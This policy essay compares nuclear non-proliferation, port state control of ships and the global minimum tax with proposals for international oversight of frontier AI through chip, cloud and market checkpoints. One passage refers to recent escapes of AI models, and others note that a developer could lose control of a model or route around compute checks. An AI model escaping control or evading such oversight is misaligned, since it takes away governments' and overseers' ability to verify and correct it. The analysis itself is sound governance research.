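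The Nuclear Suppliers Group supplements the treaty with soft law. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules. The group's guidelines are not a treaty, and its members, now 48, carry them out through their own export laws. A company that ships reactor parts without a licence can therefore face prosecution at home, even though its government has no legal duty to follow the guidelines.

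The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines are stricter than the treaty on one point. Article III allows exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state if safeguards cover the nuclear material involved in the sale. Since 1992, the group has generally required the buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. India, which had never joined the treaty and kept its weapons facilities closed to inspectors, could therefore buy very little.

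### The waiver for India

The United States wanted closer relations with India and persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India in September 2008. India had agreed to separate its civil facilities from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. It also promised to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and to follow the group's export rules. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted before agreeing.

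| | Five recognised armed states | Unarmed members | India since 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them | None allowed | No treaty duty |
| Inspections | Facilities they offer | All peaceful nuclear material | Civil facilities on an agreed list |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith | No treaty duty |
| Civil nuclear imports | Allowed | Allowed with full safeguards | Allowed for listed facilities |

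Supporters of the US-India nuclear deal argued that it brought more reactors under inspection and that India had not passed weapons technology to other countries. India was not going to disarm to join the treaty, so a stricter offer would probably have achieved nothing.

Critics answered that imported fuel could indirectly help India make weapons. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors need all of it. If it imports 300 tonnes for the reactors under inspection, it can use 300 tonnes of its own for bombs. India's arsenal has grown since 2008, though it might have grown without the imports.

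The Montreal Protocol also lets members trade with an outsider, but only if the outsider meets all the treaty's limits. India gained access to nuclear trade while meeting only some of the conditions that NPT members without nuclear weapons had accepted. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. India later applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China objected that India had not signed the NPT.

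### The record

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five recognised states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Like most arms control treaties, the treaty allows withdrawal. Article X requires three months' notice, so a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the consequences of withdrawal as limited, and notes that armed states can use their vetoes in the UN Security Council to protect themselves and their allies. The Council imposed heavy sanctions on North Korea, but only after its first test.

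Other countries gave up nuclear weapons or their programmes to build them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia, and South Korea, Taiwan and Libya abandoned weapons programmes. The treaty probably explains only part of this, since the end of the Cold War made South Africa feel safer and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. Ukraine's experience may also discourage other countries from disarming. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

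Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq. But *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* points out that intelligence services and whistleblowers helped the agency expose secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran.

Progress on disarmament has stalled. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026.

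Members review the NPT every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. On 22 May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row. Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START and any expression of concern about North Korea, but they still couldn't agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews.

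The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the result "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The lack of a final document does not change members' legal duties, but it makes it harder for states without nuclear weapons to believe that those with them will keep their side of the bargain, especially as some of the armed states are expanding their arsenals.

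### Who free-rides on whom

Many unarmed states think the five are free-riding. The unarmed states gave up the bomb and opened their facilities to inspectors, and the five benefit because they face fewer nuclear rivals. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament, but more than half a century later they still have thousands of warheads. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons told AFP after the conference that the armed states and some of their allies were undermining the treaty. In 2017, more than 120 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no armed state has joined it.

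The nuclear-armed states reply that they supply security. The United States promises to defend more than 30 allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which has given countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build their own. By this account, the allies are the free-riders, because American taxpayers pay for much of their protection. The United States and Russia can also point to the large cuts they made to their nuclear arsenals after the Cold War.

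The argument that nuclear states protect others is persuasive for American allies, but much less so for Mexico or Indonesia, which have no security guarantee and would share the consequences of a nuclear war. Nor does it release the five recognised nuclear states from their duty to negotiate disarmament, which they accepted separately from any protection they give allies. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have the weakest answer to the charge of free-riding, because they benefit from their unarmed neighbours' restraint without having promised any themselves.

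### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI has cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI, and Norway's prime minister made the same comparison when 22 leaders called for control of frontier models in September 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) outlines an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and eventually inspect data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met those standards. This resembles the nuclear suppliers' rule that restricted exports to India before 2008.

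The supply of advanced chips may be easier to control than nuclear supplies. Belfield notes that each product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips. A register of chips could begin with reports from six companies. Enriched uranium stays usable for millions of years, but chips become uncompetitive within a few years, so AI developers have to keep buying new ones from their suppliers.

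Belfield thought smuggling was too small to matter much. But Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, so a register of owners would not be enough. Inspectors would also need to know who was using the chips. His plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous computing power, and he accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it.

Critics object that AI is harder to inspect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, in which the common complaints are that software is intangible, private companies dominate development, and AI changes faster than institutions can respond. Chips also emit no radiation that could reveal a hidden data centre. One of the works Hatz reviews, by Mauricio Baker, argues that verification could still become as manageable as in nuclear arms control if inspectors focus on hardware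 and governments prepare the methods in advance.

Hardware inspections can't do much about copying. A careful inspector may notice the theft of a kilogram of plutonium because the owner has a kilogram less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. An AI agency could therefore check a large training run but could not later account for every copy of the resulting model the way the IAEA tries to account for plutonium.

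The role of private companies is a less serious obstacle. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of AI companies can decide on their own to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. But private companies also run nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects these because their governments have agreed to it. Governments could likewise require AI developers to admit inspectors. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider governing AI at home the more urgent task, and the United States still has no federal law requiring its developers to cooperate.

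Governments also disagree about the danger. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises a Foreign Affairs essay, which argues that the recent escapes of AI models have not caused enough harm to create lasting political pressure for strict oversight. Belfield replies that tests of dangerous capabilities can provide evidence before a disaster happens. Such tests may convince officials who already take the risk seriously, but a government that wants to win the AI race can dispute the results.

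Even a trusted inspector can't decide how governments will respond to its findings. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage supports the idea but notes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. Robert Trager, one of the researchers behind the certification proposal, sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now. In his Foreign Affairs essay of 3 December 2026, he instead proposes an international body to set AI standards.

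### Whether today's leaders could stay in front

Suppose the United States and China proposed an AI version of the 1967 cut-off. Countries whose developers had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before 2027 could keep doing so, and all other countries would have to stay below that level permanently.

India rejected the NPT's division between nuclear-armed and unarmed states, and many countries would have stronger reasons to reject a similar division for frontier AI. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, so Article IV let unarmed states keep most of the commercial benefits. Frontier AI is harder to split this way because the same model can write software for a bank and help an attacker break into one. A country that gave up training such models would need guaranteed access to other countries' models, and Europeans learned in June 2026 that American restrictions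 can cut off access suddenly.

The cut-off would also do nothing to prevent accidents in the leading countries. The main worry under the NPT was that more states would acquire the bomb, but a developer in one of the two leading AI countries could lose control of a new model even if every other country had stopped. The rule could reduce misuse by limiting the number of developers, but smaller countries would give up a valuable technology while the most advanced and possibly most dangerous work continued.

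Whether the two leaders agreed to a rule would depend on the balance of power it left between them. Hatz cites research on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The same research attributes the NPT's relative success to two conditions: each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty also put no ceiling on their arsenals. China might accept an AI rule that let it catch up, but such a rule would not slow the race.

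A common ceiling on both countries would be safer and fairer to everyone else, though the United States would have to give up hope of staying ahead. Belfield's design is easier for smaller countries to accept than a fixed date, because any state that meets the safety standards could buy chips. He still expects complaints from large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and thinks the agency would probably start without China.

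An expiry date might also help. The NPT originally had a 25-year term, which gave unarmed states a chance to demand progress on disarmament before renewing it. In 1995, they agreed to extend it indefinitely and lost that leverage. Countries asked to stay behind in AI would have good reason to insist on a much shorter term, with no automatic renewal.

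## Shipping rules and the global minimum tax: reaching those who did not agree

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for years the treaty's members could do little more than refuse to sell it nuclear supplies. Governments have gone further in shipping and corporate tax, where they apply rules to businesses whose home countries never accepted those rules. They do this in places where the business needs to operate anyway, such as a port where it unloads cargo or a country where it has a subsidiary.

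### Flags of convenience

A merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for enforcing safety and pollution rules on board. Many registries accept ships whose owners live and work elsewhere, so an owner can pick a country that taxes lightly or enforces the rules laxly. Such a registration is called a flag of convenience. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) lists safety requirements, taxes, sanctions and rules on working conditions among the things owners avoid this way.

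More than half of world shipping capacity is registered in Hong Kong, the Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama, according to Human Progress, a website that opposes licensing AI. The United States registered half of the world total in the 1950s and now registers 0.57 per cent.

This kind of leakage is unusually easy because a tanker can switch registries and keep sailing between the same two ports for the same owner. A country that tightens its rules loses registration fees, while an oil spill usually reaches another country's coast, so registries have little reason to be strict.

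### "No more favourable treatment"

Under Article 3, the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (MARPOL) applies only to ships that fly a party's flag or operate under a party's authority. On its own, that article would give owners a reason to register in a country that never joined. Article 5 removes that advantage by requiring parties to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment". RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties*, which reproduces the procedures for port inspectors, lists the same clause in treaties on safety at sea, load limits, crew training, hull paint and ballast water.

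The clause works in three steps:

1. A ship from a non-party enters a party's port. The party doesn't need the flag state's consent to inspect it, because a country has authority over ships that choose to enter its ports.
2. An inspector goes aboard. A party's ship can show certificates that it meets the treaty's standards. A non-party's ship has none, so the inspector judges from the condition of the ship and the competence of the crew whether it is equally safe.
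3. If the inspector finds a serious fault, the port authority detains the ship until the owner repairs it. A ship that keeps failing can lose access to the region's ports.

The flag state still has no duties under the treaty, but its shipowners have to meet the standard if they want to trade with countries that joined.

A strict port acting alone would lose business to its neighbours. In 1982, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries therefore agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) to inspect foreign ships by common rules. The Paris MoU now has 28 members, including Canada, though it suspended Russia in May 2022. Ships with cargo for mainland Europe have "virtually no choice" but to unload at a port that applies these rules, according to the Paris MoU (2024).

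The memorandum is soft law, an agreement between agencies rather than a treaty. Inspectors get their power to detain ships from national law. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (2017) notes that a 2009 EU directive backs the memorandum in member states. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2024) recommended amending British regulations to keep them in line with the memorandum.

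### Inspections and the lists of flags

The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 60 per cent of them, most often in fire safety. They detained ships 688 times (4.18 per cent of inspections), and the authorities issued 19 bans. Other regions have similar agreements, and The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* puts the worldwide total at about 75,000 inspections a year.

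Inspectors check riskier ships more often. Under the Paris rules, a low-risk ship is due for inspection every two or three years and a high-risk ship every five or six months. Suppose an owner saves $200,000 a year by neglecting a ship, and a detention costs $500,000 in repairs and lost business. If inspectors come once a year and detain such ships 30 per cent of the time, the owner expects to lose $150,000 a year, which is less than neglect saves. If they come twice a year, the expected loss rises to $300,000, which is more than it saves.

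A ship's risk rating depends partly on its flag. The Paris MoU places flags on white, grey and black lists according to the share of their ships' inspections that led to detention over three years. The benchmark is 7 per cent, with a margin for chance. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections, which makes the benchmark 401 detentions and the margin about 32 either way. A flag with that many inspections is on the white list with up to 369 detentions and on the black list with more than 433. Panama had 338, which puts it on the white list.

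| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share of inspections | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3 per cent | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 per cent | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 per cent | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 per cent | White |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8 per cent | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2 per cent | Black |
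| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9 per cent | Black |

The most popular flags of convenience are all on the white list. Ships from a listed registry can qualify as low-risk and be inspected less often, which saves their owners money. Port inspections have thus given registries a commercial reason to compete on quality as well as on laxity. But the benchmark is lenient enough that Liberia and Panama both make the white list even though their ships do worse than average in European ports.

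### Whether inspections make ships safer

In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, inspectors reported 63 per cent fewer faults than they had the time before. Some of that drop may be chance, since a ship that does unusually badly at one inspection will tend to do better at the next whatever its owner does. The figure also measures faults found by inspectors rather than accidents.

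Accidents are rarer and harder to study. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections with six years of accident records. It found a measurable effect of inspections on the probability of very serious accidents, but not of less serious ones. The evidence that inspectors look at the right things is better. In *Predictive power of inspection outcomes for future shipping accidents*, ships with above-average scores for faults had about six times the risk of a total loss.

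Inspectors also miss many dangerous ships. More than 70 per cent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected in the same year, according to research reported by TradeWinds. Some weren't due for an inspection, but the researchers estimated that better prediction could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. The 2017 study of European inspections found that countries differ significantly in how often their inspectors detect a fault or detain a ship, so an owner with a bad ship may still benefit from choosing the right port.

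The detention rate in Europe has been well above its pre-pandemic level for several years, and detentions in the Asia-Pacific region more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. The Paris MoU found no single kind of fault behind the European increase. It says the higher rate may be a sign of falling standards, although the rate would also rise if inspectors got better at targeting bad ships.

### Ships that never enter the port

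The shadow fleet consists largely of old tankers that carry oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran. A tanker can load in a Russian Baltic port, sail past Denmark and France, and unload in Asia without entering a port under the Paris rules. Other countries' inspectors may check it at the end of the voyage, but a spill on the way could hit European coasts. These coastal states have limited power to stop the tanker, because the law of the sea gives foreign ships a right of passage.

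Sanctions made this problem worse. The EU no longer lets most Russian oil arrive by sea, so tankers carrying it have no reason to call at EU ports and lose nothing if refused entry. Banning a trade also ends the port inspections that came with it, though the ban may be worth having for other reasons.

Some ships also fly false flags. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes ships that use a country's flag without its knowledge and have no genuine registration. The performance lists can't put pressure on a registry over a ship it never accepted. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the Paris MoU's committee decided in May 2026 to develop guidance for inspectors who suspect fraudulent papers. The guidance will help only with ships that come into port.

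### How the minimum tax reaches low-tax countries

Multinational companies can shift profits between countries, much as shipowners can change flags. A group can assign a patent to a subsidiary on a low-tax island and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it, which lets the group report much of its profit on the island. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a plan to tax large groups at 15 per cent or more in every country where they operate. The plan covers groups with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

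The low-tax country has the first chance to collect the missing tax, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, two rules allow others to do so:

- Under the income inclusion rule, the parent company's country collects it.
- Under the undertaxed profits rule, if the parent's country doesn't collect it either, other countries where the group operates do, and divide it according to the group's staff and physical assets in each.

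Suppose a German group has a subsidiary on an island. The subsidiary earns 100 and pays 5 in tax, which is 10 less than the minimum.

| | Island collects | Germany collects from this profit | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Germany applies the rules and the island stays out | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| The island adds a top-up tax | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The group pays 15 whether or not the island takes part, so the island's low rate no longer attracts it. If the island stays out, it leaves 10 for Germany to collect. If Germany had no such rule either, France and Japan could share the 10, provided the group operated in both countries and both had adopted the second rule.

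Germany earns 10 by enforcing the tax rule, so it has a reason to enforce it even if no other country does. In this respect the penalty resembles the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club rather than a boycott.

The rules leave room for some competition by exempting part of the profit, depending on the group's payroll and physical assets in the country. If this exempts 20 of the 100, the missing 10 per cent applies to the other 80 and Germany collects only 8. An island where the group has factories can therefore keep more of its advantage than one where it has only a registered address.

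A low-tax country might also try to charge the extra tax only to companies that would otherwise pay it abroad, while keeping its low rate for everyone else. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) reports guidance from September that such conditional taxes will generally not count towards the 15 per cent minimum. Other countries could therefore still collect the extra tax.

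All of this rests on soft law. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) describes the rules as a "common approach". No country has to adopt them, but one that does must follow the agreed design, and all members of the negotiating group accept that others may apply them. Legislation made the rules binding. The EU adopted a directive in 2022, Britain passed its law in 2023, and more than 60 countries had introduced the tax by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

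### How American companies became exempt

The United States helped negotiate the plan but never adopted these rules, so other countries could have applied both to American groups. A Dutch holding company in such a group could have owed tax under the first rule, and a French subsidiary under the second, even for profits the group made in the United States.

President Trump withdrew American support for the rules in January 2025, calling them an extraterritorial claim on American income. His administration demanded an exemption, and Republicans in Congress prepared to retaliate. Section 899 of their tax bill would have raised taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. It became known as the "revenge tax", according to Meijburg's *G7 Statement on global minimum taxes* (2025).

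The senators then dropped Section 899, and on 28 June the G7 (2025) accepted that American groups should be fully exempt from both rules. The G7 called the removal of Section 899 "crucial" to this understanding, so the exchange is unusually explicit for a diplomatic text.

The wider negotiating group of 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to the exemption in January 2026, as OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) announced. The exemption is open to multinational groups from any country with suitable minimum taxes at home and abroad, but Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reported that only the United States was on the list of qualifying countries. Other countries can ask for an assessment in 2027 or 2028.

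The American argument had some merit. The United States already taxes its companies' foreign profits, generally at 14 per cent or more (Armitage and Perez 2026, in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*). Companies also complained that following the new rules cost them far more than the tax itself. But the American tax pools profits from different countries. Suppose an American group earns 100 in Germany, where it pays 30, and 100 on the island, where it pays 5. Its average rate is 17.5 per cent, so it owes the United States nothing more. The global rules apply to each country separately, so the group would still owe 10 on its island profits.

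American groups are still subject to domestic top-up taxes, so an island with such a tax collects 10 from an American subsidiary, as it would from a German one. Zorka Milin, a tax campaigner quoted by the International Bar Association, says the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax.

However, the island can now use a low rate to attract American groups again. If it has no top-up tax, no other country can use the two rules to collect the 10 from an American subsidiary. The OECD package therefore requires any top-up tax to apply to all groups alike, so the island can't collect it from German groups while keeping its low rate for American ones. It could still drop the tax altogether if it cares more about attracting American groups.

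Armitage and Perez think the agreement may also encourage companies to locate in the United States. The negotiating group has promised to examine such effects by 2029, including changes in corporate structure and profits moving to countries without a top-up tax. It has also promised to act on any substantial risk, but it hasn't said what it would do if the United States objected.

The exemption is also soft law, and countries have to write it into their own statutes. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *What a relief*, Britain said it would apply the exemption from 1 January 2026, while Switzerland has traditionally been reluctant to legislate retroactively. Belgium's Constitutional Court ruled in September that an American business group could continue its case against the second rule, because the rule might still affect American companies' Belgian subsidiaries (Pinner 2026, *US Group Can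 Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*).

A penalty that pays for itself can still fail against an outsider that can retaliate. If Germany can collect 10 but expects American retaliation to cost it 15, it is better off giving up the 10. The rule still works against the island, whose retaliation would cost Germany almost nothing. The countries most likely to escape such a rule are therefore those whose participation matters most. Governments did keep the part they could defend most easily, a tax on profits that companies report in their own territory.

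### Gates for AI

Both devices need a gate that the outsider must pass and a fault that someone can see there. Ports work because ships have to unload and because rust, broken fire doors and untrained crews are visible on board. The minimum tax works because large groups have subsidiaries in many countries and have to report their profits and taxes. Researchers have suggested several such gates for AI:

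| Gate | Who would check | What they could see | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Regulators where the company sells | The released model and the company's documents | Sell elsewhere, or let people download the weights |
| Advanced chips | Exporting governments | Who buys chips in large numbers | Smuggle, rent or make chips |
| Cloud computing | The companies that rent out computing power | The customer and the amount of computing | Build a data centre, or rent in a laxer country |

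The EU already sets conditions for AI models to enter its market, and certifying whole countries would extend this method to trade in AI products. Belfield proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to accumulate enough of the latest chips to train frontier models. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips and forbidding them to serve unlicensed AI companies.

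Cloud companies could do some of the checking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) calls them a "natural checkpoint" for rules that apply above a computing threshold, and adds that governments could use the same oversight to check whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments. But like a ship's tonnage, the amount of computing behind a model can show that it needs an inspection, not whether it is dangerous.

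Developers could also avoid a single country's checks, just as ships can avoid a single strict port. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that unilateral rules would push malicious actors and high-risk projects into countries with less scrutiny. It suggests a club that limits access to the best chips to those who join, though it also sees a risk to the American chip industry. Trager and colleagues point to existing export agreements in which members promise not to undercut one another by approving a sale that another member has refused.

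Human Progress predicts that licensing AI would drive start-ups to new flags of convenience with low taxes and friendly rules. Start-ups could well move their registration, but they would still have to follow European rules if they wanted European customers, just as ships registered in Panama still face inspection in Rotterdam.

Nussbaum's stronger objection is that if owners of huge, easily tracked ships can escape regulation, owners of software will find it easier. He imagines a company in Bermuda that uses an Irish firm's algorithm in a Brazilian data centre and channels its profits through Guernsey, to influence an election in another country. No single checkpoint would reveal the whole scheme. Frontier training is easier to detect than a scheme like this, but a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, and an open-weight model can spread without passing any checkpoint,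 much as the shadow fleet bypasses European ports.

Countries also differ in what they can withhold. American companies design most advanced AI chips and run the largest cloud services, so the United States could deny both to Chinese developers, but other governments can hardly deny them to American ones. Dutch and Taiwanese companies control essential steps in making the chips, yet a government that withheld those from the United States would risk the kind of retaliation that ended the tax dispute. Europe's most practical option is to set conditions for access to its own market. If the tax case is a guide, rules for models that companies sell in Europe are more likely to survive American pressure than rules for models that a company trains and uses only in California.
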